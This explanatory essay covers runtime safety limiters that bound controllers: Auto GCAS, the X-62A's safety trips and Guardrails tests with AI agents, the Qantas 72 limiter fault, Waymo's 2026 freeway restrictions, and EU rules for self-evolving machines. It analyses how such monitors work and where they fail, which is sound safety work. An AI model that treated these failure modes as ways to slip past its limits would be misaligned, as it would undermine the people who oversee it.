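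Pilots fly working aircraft into the ground because they black out, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Human pilots, rather than learned controllers, were flying all the jets that Auto GCAS saved, so its record is evidence about human error.

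### The last safe moment

The system works in a continuous loop:

1. It locates the jet by satellite and looks up the ground ahead in a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. If waiting any longer would bring the recovery path too close to the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
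5. Once the jet is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

This is a Simplex arrangement with a person in place of the learned controller. The height the jet loses during the recovery is roughly

height lost = speed × sin(dive angle) × delay + speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) / (9.81 × (pull − 1))

where the delay covers the roll and the build-up of the pull, and the pull is in multiples of normal gravity (g). The table assumes a speed of 200 m/s, a delay of 1.5 s and a pull of 5 g. The last column adds two seconds for a pilot to react to a warning.

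| Dive angle | Height at which an automatic recovery must start | Height at which a warning must sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 70 m | 140 m |
| 30° | 290 m | 490 m |
| 60° | 770 m | 1,120 m |

A pilot attacking a ground target in a 30-degree dive may have good reason to be at 400 m. A warning system would already have sounded by then, but an automatic system can wait another 110 m before acting. The automatic system's first save came during such an attack. A programme manager quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said it "kicked on at the very last possible second".

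### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. "Do no harm" means the system must not make a safe flight dangerous, for instance by pulling up into another aircraft or acting on a faulty height reading. "Do not impede" means it must not interfere with the pilot during normal flying, including aggressive flying close to the ground. Air Combat Command's rule is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

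The system's purpose comes last because nearly all flying time involves no imminent crash. Suppose a pilot flies 200 hours a year, and a jet without protection would hit the ground once in 100,000 hours. If the system pulled up needlessly once in 100 hours, the pilot would experience two needless pull-ups a year and one rescue in 500 years. Many pilots would switch it off. A system that can prevent 98 per cent of crashes but is on only half the time prevents about 49 per cent, fewer than one that can prevent 90 per cent and stays on.

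The developers therefore tested for nuisance interventions as well as for successful recoveries. An early test campaign put an F-16 through about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Castrejon (2023) reports in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* that a test pilot flew an F-35 low through West Virginia in June 2019 to confirm that the system gave no false warnings near the ground. The Air Force does not appear to have published a measured rate of nuisance interventions in service. That rate would be more useful than another account of a rescue, because it would show how much disruption pilots accept in return for the protection.

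Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system. An override protects a human pilot against a faulty limiter. A learned controller should not have an override, because it could cancel the limit just when the limit is needed.

### The record

The latest official count appears to be the one Castrejon gave in June 2023, of 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved. That is about one aircraft every nine months since the system entered service. The total may well be higher now, as the count is more than three years old.

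A "save" is partly a judgement, because nobody can know what the pilot would have done without the system. In May 2016 a trainee in Arizona blacked out in a turn. Auto GCAS rolled his jet upright and raised the nose with a few thousand feet to spare, and he remembers waking to hear the word "recover". He might have died otherwise, but a Taiwanese pilot without the system survived a similar blackout in December 2025. His jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before another pilot's calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Some of the 13 pilots might also have recovered without the system.

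AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this kind. Even if that is right, one in 50 would still happen. In most of the fatal crashes that officials and reporters discuss in connection with Auto GCAS, the jet did not have it:

- In 2001 a test pilot, Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died in an F-16 without the system. A squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command believed it could have saved them.
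- In 2014 a pilot named LaCourse died in the same month as the first save, when the Air Force had only just begun the retrofit.
- Taiwan lost an F-16 on a mountainside in 2018, and two more in 2020 and 2022 after their pilots blacked out. Its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and the system needs digital ones.

Taiwan lost another jet off its east coast on the night of 6 January 2026. Captain Hsin Po-yi reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, and the jet then disappeared. The air force responded by pressing Washington to speed up the installation of Auto GCAS (FlightGlobal, *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*). But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer. If he is right, the same fault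 would have disabled both the pilot's instruments and Auto GCAS.

Even so, the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s.

Some of this experience should carry over to a learned controller, because the limiter checks only the jet's path and the terrain, not the reason for the dive. But after the recovery, a pilot who has regained consciousness will normally stop diving, while a learned controller that dived because it misjudged the situation may dive again as soon as it gets control back.

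### AI agents in the X-62A

The Air Force avoided that problem in its own AI flights by handing control to a person instead. Its X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base has used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. In 2022 engineers gave it enough computing power to run learned controllers, which the Air Force calls agents, without changing its old limiter.

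The Air Current, a trade publication, describes that limiter, which was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The limits are tighter than what the aircraft can physically do, and Kerianne Hobbs of AFRL calls the space inside them a "sandbox" in Castrejon's article. The Air Force has not published the values for load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) or altitude. In June 2023 the limiter apparently still had no limit on where the jet could fly, because Hobbs was then hoping that research would add a geofence.

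The pilots could also disengage the agent themselves, but that helps less when the aircraft are close together. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that in the 2023 dogfights the X-62A and a piloted F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been on a collision course, they would have met 1.1 seconds later. Hardly any pilot could notice a mistake, press a switch and steer away in that time. The teams built up to these head-on passes by flying defensive manoeuvres first.

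The published counts come from several campaigns, and the first two may overlap. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* covers the first campaign, Aerospace America covers the missile tests, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) covers the most recent campaign.

| Campaign | Task for the agents | Amount of testing |
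|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Advanced fighter manoeuvres | 12 test flights |
| Dogfighting programme, to September 2023 | Combat against a piloted F-16 | 21 test flights |
| Missile tests | Evading a simulated missile | About six flights, at least five agents |
| April 2026 | Intercepting a real T-38 jet by infrared sensor | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

Over the 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. Nobody could have recertified the software at that pace. The arrangement allowed such frequent changes because the limiter stayed the same when the agents changed. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

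According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This does not show how often the agents reached a limit, because an automatic trip would disconnect an agent before the pilot needed to. The Air Force announcement has no count of these trips. The number of crew takeovers in the missile tests would not show it either, because the crew took over when an agent exceeded its safety parameters, but also when it dodged the missile or was hit. A table of trips per flight hour for each limit would show how much of the safety came from the limiter and how much from agents staying within the limits on their own.

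At least one developer did change an agent's behaviour. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, so engineers trained it with a rule linking closing speed to distance. The company reports immediate improvement. Like the rover's caution near walls, this learned limit makes the monitor less likely to trip but cannot replace it, especially since the programme manager, quoted by SpaceWar, found some differences between the agents' real and simulated flights.

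The X-62A is a weak model for other aircraft in one respect: its fallback controller is a trained test pilot, and an uncrewed fighter needs an automatic fallback. In April 2026 the school tested new safety rules for this purpose with an agent from an outside developer. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the rules as a way to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, but gives no results.

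### The Guardrails trials

In an earlier, better-documented test of such a limiter, the X-62A flew in September 2024 with Guardrails, a 3Laws product that builds on control barrier functions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws. The Air Force funded the research and flew the tests with the company, but it does not seem to have published its own assessment. A human pilot flew the aircraft and was told to push against the limits, so these flights did not test Guardrails with an AI agent.

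Guardrails continuously simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and checks whether the jet could still complete it within its limits. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × h)

Here h measures how much room is left before the backup manoeuvre would break a limit, and β sets how abruptly control shifts. λ is close to 0 when there is plenty of room, so the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 when there is none, which gives the backup manoeuvre full control. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a geofence at 40 degrees per second and the backup manoeuvre commands a roll away from it at 20. When λ is 0.37, the jet still rolls towards the fence at 18 degrees per second. The commands cancel out when λ is two thirds, and the jet rolls away at 14 degrees per second when λ is 0.9.

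| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | Brief overshoots by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept, but the jet bounced up and down near the limits |
| Geofence | A straight line on the map | Kept, with the jet flying parallel to the line |

In one geofence test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet into the forbidden area but could not. In another, the pilot turned hard towards the fence while descending to the floor. Guardrails turned the jet away and let him pull up, but limited the commanded load factor to 4 g.

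Singletary wrote in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) that Guardrails automatically prevented pilots from exceeding the set limits. His later paper is more accurate because it reports the overshoots in load factor. They happened because Guardrails clipped the command using a model that treats the aircraft's response as a simple delay, while the real response is more complicated. A margin inside the limit would fix this. The bouncing, which came from control shifting back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre, is harder to fix because a stronger intervention would reduce it but leave the pilot less control. Guardrails also stepped in rather far above the altitude floor, which pilots on a low-level mission would probably find a nuisance.

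The limits also affect one another. A level turn at a given bank angle requires

load factor = 1 / cos(bank angle), and radius = speed² / (9.81 × tan(bank angle))

At 200 m/s, a jet in a level turn banked at 75 degrees pulls 3.9 g and has a turn radius of 1.1 km. Under a load-factor limit of 2 g, it can bank only 60 degrees and the radius grows to 2.4 km. An engineer who lowers the limit this far to protect the pilot must therefore set the geofence to trigger more than a kilometre earlier.

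The set limits did not cover every risk. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and in the model Guardrails does not control airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. There were also few tests. Even if we disregard the overshoots, 14 successes in 14 attempts show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. The altitude floor was a sensible choice, though, because a jet that broke through it would still have been more than 18,000 feet up.

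### Qantas Flight 72

Sometimes the limiter itself causes the danger. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down, although nothing was wrong with its flight path. The computers ran conventional software. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

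The computers protect the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle of attack is too high, by lowering the nose. Three separate units supply the computers with flight data, including the angle of attack. Two minutes after one of these units began to send false spikes, the computers commanded the nose down, although there was no danger of a stall. FlightGlobal reports that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

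The ATSB found that the other two units worked correctly throughout, so the aircraft had the information it needed to ignore the third. For example, if two units read 2 degrees and the third reads 50, the middle value is 2. The computers instead used a more elaborate method, which handled single spikes by briefly holding an earlier value. This method could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart from one unit, according to the report passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* notes that the unit's manufacturer had not foreseen this kind of fault in its failure analysis. Investigators never established what caused the spikes.

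This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. That is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would fall within performance level e, the best, if those levels counted design flaws. A limiter can therefore be extremely reliable by the usual measure and still injure more than a hundred people in one flight. Testing was unlikely to find the flaw, since the same type of unit had malfunctioned similarly on two other flights without upsetting the aircraft.

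Airbus redesigned the method for processing the angle of attack. Designers can also restrict how hard a limiter may intervene. Unrestrained passengers hit the ceiling only if the load factor falls below zero, so the lower limit of 0.2 g in the Guardrails trials would have kept them in their seats. Restricting the limiter also weakens its response to a real stall, which may be acceptable at cruising height, where there is plenty of room to recover, but could be fatal close to the ground.

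How reliable a limiter's inputs need to be depends on what it does with them. If a false reading sets off a safety trip on the X-62A, a pilot takes over and the test flight loses a few minutes. But a false height reading that makes Auto GCAS pull up hard may send the jet into another aircraft in its formation. The rule of doing no harm suggests that Auto GCAS should not intervene when its data are unreliable, which leaves a pilot in control. In a fighter with only a learned controller on board, nothing would then stop that controller from flying into the ground. Such an aircraft needs enough independent sensors to keep the limiter working if one fails.

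## Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand driverless taxis in American cities, using software that relies heavily on trained neural networks. The cars have no driver on board to take over, so Waymo has to decide in advance where the software may drive. Between April and November 2026, the cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times. Waymo responded by restricting where they could go, and some of these restrictions worked much better than others.

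### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. A company's domain might include every street in a city but exclude freeways and driving in heavy snow. Waymo calls its domain the "approved scope of operation" in its filings with the federal government.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles requires most companies to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain before they apply to deploy their cars. The California Public Utilities Commission must also approve the passenger service. Waymo asked in January 2026 to serve more of northern and southern California, and the commission agreed in August (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). A company can narrow its domain much more quickly because it can do so on its own.

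The simplest way to keep a car inside its domain is to plan only routes that stay inside it. Routing software typically treats the map as a network of road segments, each with an expected travel time, and searches for the quickest route to the destination. If an engineer marks a segment as closed, the search skips it. Suppose a trip takes 18 minutes by freeway and 31 by city streets. With the freeway marked closed, the search returns the 31-minute route. Weather limits can work the same way, by closing segments during a flood warning.

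This kind of freeway restriction applies before the trip starts, so the car needs no stopping distance to obey it. A drone's geofence, by contrast, checks the drone's position while it moves. Cars need a similar check if the limit changes during a trip. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that officials can declare during an incident, which driverless cars must leave or stay out of.

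### A flooded road in San Antonio

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it, a procedure known as a recall. Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls, so it changes their software or scope of operation itself, without anyone taking them to a dealer.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit on 20 April. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

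A car in deep water floats once it displaces its own weight, whatever its speed. A 2,200 kg car with a floor area of 9 m² floats when the water is about 24 cm above its underside. A lower speed limit would therefore not have removed the hazard, but keeping the car off the road would have.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 affected cars received the new limits. These were an interim remedy because they kept the cars away from the conditions that exposed the software fault without fixing it. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not yet supplied a final remedy.

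Such a limit depends on the accuracy of the flood forecast. If nobody had flagged a flooded road, the car would presumably still have slowed down and driven into the water.

The filings suggest that Waymo can load these limits without replacing the driving software, though they do not show how separate the two are. They list changes of scope separately from software updates. Waymo applied the flood limits to its whole fleet in a day, while a software update in June took almost two weeks. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) also describes a freeway restriction as a change to the scope of vehicle operations, made while new software was still under development.

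A limit that can be changed separately is not necessarily independent of the driving software. The flood filing attributes the limits partly to the cars' maps, which the driving software presumably also uses. It also defines the defective product as the driving system before the 20 April changes, which suggests that the limits are part of that system. None of the filings mentions an independent geofence like NASA's Safeguard. If Waymo has none, its limits hold only as long as the driving software follows the planned route.

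### Thirteen entries in the spring

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, Arizona. The closures were planned, so a map could have included them. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

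On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active roadworks by driving between the cones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a Bay Area couple said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police behind it. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

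The second cause can lead a car into a closed lane even if it has detected the cones. The filing does not describe Waymo's planner, but planning software commonly assigns a penalty to each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest. In an invented example, braking hard in front of a fast lorry carries a penalty of 8 points and driving between cones carries 5, so the car drives between the cones. Engineers can raise the penalty for cones to 20, but an absolute ban could be dangerous too, because a closed lane may occasionally be the only way to avoid a crash.

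On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and addressed the root causes. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, which covered 3,871 cars. New software followed from 16 June. It was meant to:

- recognise roadworks better and give them more weight against other hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone
- respond better to emergency vehicles there

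Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and to let remote staff help more if a car entered them anyway.

Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA, four days before the last one received the new software. Presumably only updated cars returned at first. Passengers seem to have waited longer, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July.

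### Eleven more in the autumn

The problem continued with the new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents showing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

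These eight presumably include two incidents that California later cited. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, for instance while a crew clears debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

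Waymo restricted its operations on 6 November to make its cars less likely to enter closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. By the 11th, all 4,488 cars had the interim remedy, which Rivers describes as simply removing their ability to use freeways.

California imposed its ban the same day. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The ban covers every freeway in the state but not surface streets. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries.

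The order became public on 17 November, when Waymo also confirmed that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Two days later the company filed recall 26E086 for the closed-lane fault. On 30 November the fault still had no final remedy, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways.

| Start of limit | What it excluded | Lifted after | Next reported entries |
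|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 April | Freeway driving, extent not given | Better handling of closures | Seven, on 18 May |
| 19 May | Freeway driving, extent not given | New software | Eight, from 1 October |
| 6 November | Areas with closed freeway lanes | Not lifted | Three, on 9 November |
| 11 November | All freeways | Still in force on 30 November | |

### Why the narrower limit failed

The 6 November limit is the only one in the table that clearly failed while in force. To keep cars away from closed lanes, Waymo needs a map of closures, which change by the hour, whereas a ban on all freeways requires only a map of the freeways, which hardly changes from year to year.

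| Type of closure | Notice | What a map can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned roadworks | Days or weeks | Keep cars away, if the crew keeps to the schedule |
| Closure after a crash | None | Keep later cars away, once somebody reports it |
| Police traffic break | None, and it moves | Very little |

A rough formula for the remaining entries is

entries = closures on the cars' routes × share missing from the map × share of those that the software misses

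Suppose the fleet's routes lead past 1,000 closures a week, the map lacks 10 per cent of them, and the software misses 1 per cent of the unmapped ones. One car a week then enters a closed lane. However, whatever keeps a closure off the map may also make it harder to recognise, as with a crash scene marked by two cones and a patrol car. If the software therefore misses 10 per cent of the unmapped closures, ten cars a week enter closed lanes.

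The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars entered roadworks on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. These four days account for 18 of the 24 entries, assuming the recall documents include the three cars near Burlingame. Every car of a generation runs much the same software, so if one car wrongly enters a closure, the next is likely to do the same. If 20 Waymos an hour pass a ramp and a new closure takes half an hour to appear on the map, ten of them arrive with an outdated map.

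An automatic rule could limit such clusters by closing a stretch of road to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car entered a closed lane there. The stretch would stay closed to the fleet until a person had checked it. If all the entries on each of the four days happened at one site and far enough apart in time, this rule would have prevented 14 of them. It would not have prevented the first entry each day, and it would require a way to detect that the first car was in the wrong place. Waymo's June software was supposed to detect possible construction zones, but the reports do not indicate whether a detection closed the road to other cars.

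Some faults can occur almost anywhere, so excluding certain areas from the map would not prevent them. On the same day as recall 26E086, Waymo filed another for cars that failed to obey people directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong describes a collision in May in which a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle. An officer may direct traffic at almost any junction, so Waymo could only repair the software or stop the service. It completed the repair on 6 November.

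### What would justify reopening the freeways

The complete ban works without evidence about the driving software, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but lifting the ban requires that evidence. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. Showing this means verifying a learned controller, which an outside limit is meant to avoid.

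Such evidence is hard to judge, as the June repair shows. Cars returned to freeways nine days after the first software update. In the five weeks before the May restriction, entries had happened on only three dates, so nine days without one would have been weak evidence that the update worked. Waymo no doubt also tested the software in other ways, but the filing contains no test results.

A longer wait might not have revealed the problem either. If no car entered a closed lane between 25 June and 1 October, Waymo had 14 weeks without an incident. From those weeks alone, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that cars entered closed lanes less than once every 33 days on average. Over the next five weeks, they did so about once every five days. Conditions had probably changed by then, because more cars were driving more freeway miles. Freeway service had also reached Austin, which the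 May pause had not affected.

Counting closures would be more informative than counting days. Suppose again that the cars' routes lead past 1,000 closures a week. To have no more than one entry a year, the software could miss at most one closure in 52,000. To show this with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 156,000 closures in a row without an entry. If the map reliably kept the cars away from 90% of closures, the software would have to handle only the rest, and about 15,600 would be enough. So even a map too incomplete to protect anyone by itself can make it much easier to verify that the software is reliable enough.

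Waymo can collect some of this evidence without exposing road workers to driverless cars, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist has to stop the car from entering a closure, that would count as a failure. The tests should include closures that Waymo has deliberately left off the map, because the software has to handle those without the map's help. A major software update would weaken the evidence collected before it.

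An earlier repair is a reason for caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymos that stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had already updated the affected cars when it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo had reported the update.

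During the year, Waymo also lost sole control over when its cars can return to freeways in California. The filings describe the spring restrictions as decisions by Waymo's own safety committee, and NHTSA's June letter acknowledged the recall without approving the repair. The state's DMV must now review the evidence and, according to Potter, has set no timetable. Elsewhere, Waymo stopped freeway driving voluntarily and can presumably resume it on its own judgement.

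### Waymo's position and the cost of the ban

According to Engadget, Waymo called the two November recalls "standard steps" in validating its technology as it expands to more complex driving, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with 24 entries in seven months, most of which happened several at a time and 11 of which came after a repair.

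Waymo reports that none of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury. With so few incidents, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a collision is still about 24 per cent per entry. Closed lanes may also have workers on foot in them, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill several people.

Waymo argues more broadly that its cars are safer than human drivers, claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. If those figures are right, a passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi because the Waymo now takes too long is probably worse off. But the figures are overall averages, and most of Waymo's driving has probably been on city streets, so they are weak evidence of how safely its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

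The ban mainly makes passengers' trips longer. Driving 25 km takes 15 minutes on a freeway at 100 km/h, but 43 minutes on city streets at an average of 35 km/h. Waymo also loses business, since each car can make fewer trips a day and some long trips are no longer worth taking. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been able to use freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, so most areas were unaffected. Waymo says it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

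Cars approach roadworks faster on freeways than on city streets. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 85 m to stop from 65 mph (105 km/h) and 22 m from 30 mph (48 km/h). The software therefore has to recognise the cones from almost four times as far away on a freeway. Stopping is also less safe on a freeway, because a stationary car in a lane may be hit from behind. This may partly answer Planetizen's question of why freeways, supposedly the easiest roads for driverless cars, have proved so difficult.

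The ban may also shift some risk to other people. Trips that used to take the freeway now pass more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. For human drivers, American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Whether the ban makes Waymo's service safer overall therefore depends on its own crash rates on the two kinds of road, including rare but potentially severe crashes in construction zones.

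## Limits as a legal duty in Europe

Companies that sell robots in Europe will soon have a legal duty to set limits before the sale, whereas Waymo chose most of its freeway limits itself and California stepped in only after they had failed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational risk organisation, confirmed the date in August 2026. The Regulation covers robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids, but not cars, military machines or most aircraft.

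### The duties on control systems

The main rules for learned controllers are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. Some apply to every machine and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation does not define.

| Duty | What the text requires | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within bounds | The control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving |
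| Record decisions | Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions and retain them for a year | Self-evolving |
| Allow correction | It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe | Self-evolving |
| Protect the limits | The maker sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous | All |

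The last rule expressly includes the machine's learning phase. It doesn't forbid learning, only changes that could lead to a hazardous situation.

The duty to record covers only the software that performs safety functions. If a conventional limiter stops an arm, the data should show what the limiter detected and when it acted, but need not show why the learned controller moved the arm towards a person. The maker has to provide the data only to show an authority that the machine complies, so the duty will not produce public figures on how often limiters intervene.

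The word "task" makes the first duty broader than a geofence and harder for a limiter to enforce. The maker defines the task and may be tempted to keep the definition vague, but a vague task such as "handling goods" includes handling knives and glass, which the risk assessment must then cover.

None of these duties specifies a numerical limit for speed, force or distance. They are also not quite absolute, since a maker must come as close as possible to a requirement's objective if the state of the art does not allow the maker to meet it.

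### A warehouse arm with a monthly update

Suppose a company sells a robot arm that moves closed boxes of up to 5 kg from a shelf to a conveyor. A neural network chooses the grips and paths, and the company replaces it every month with a version trained on new data. A conventional limiter caps the arm's speed at 1.0 m/s and stops it when a laser scanner detects a person within 1.19 m, the protective distance from the earlier factory example.

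| Part of the design | Fixed before sale | Free to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Closed boxes of up to 5 kg | Order of picking, type of grip |
| Movement space | The edges of the cell | Paths inside the cell |
| Safety limits | 1.0 m/s, stop at 1.19 m | Changes that cannot create a hazard |
| Learned controller | The kinds of update that the risk assessment covers | The network itself |

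The arm travels 0.25 m between detection and standstill, so the limiter has to trigger a stop at least that far inside the edge of the cell.

The risk assessment must include hazards the maker can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Since nobody can predict what next year's network will command, the practical solution is to assume it may command anything the motors can do and to show that the limiter would still keep the arm within safe limits. The assessment then also covers later networks, provided the task, the limiter and the arm stay the same.

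Three invented updates show how this works:

- One update asks for 1.5 m/s. The limiter clips the command to 1.0 m/s, so the safety limits have not changed.
- Another update also raises the limiter's cap to 1.5 m/s. The protective distance grows to 1.67 m, but the arm still stops only when someone is within 1.19 m, so it could hit a person while moving. The Regulation forbids this change.
- A third update starts to pick up 10 kg boxes. Nobody has touched a setting, but the arm now brakes more slowly. If its braking is a quarter weaker, it needs 1.40 m.

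The third update is the easiest to overlook. The limiter could prevent it by weighing each box and stopping the arm if the box is too heavy.

Under Section 1.1.9, the machine must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software. A separate log must cover each version of safety software for five years after upload. If the network, which is updated monthly, counted as safety software, that log would cover about 60 versions.

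Customers can also change the arm. A warehouse that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again. A change is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

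A literal reading leaves a gap. If a warehouse loads its own network and the arm begins to pack the wrong medicine, guards or bracing would not help, so the change would not count as a substantial modification. The original maker's duty to correct non-compliant machines may not help either, because the fault came from someone else's software.

### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Before selling most machines, the maker checks them itself and declares that they comply. For some categories, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has put forward for such assessments. The European Parliament's summary of the law lists six such categories. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with built-in self-evolving systems that perform a safety function.

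| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned controller behind a conventional limiter | The arm's maker |
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Its maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, otherwise a notified body |
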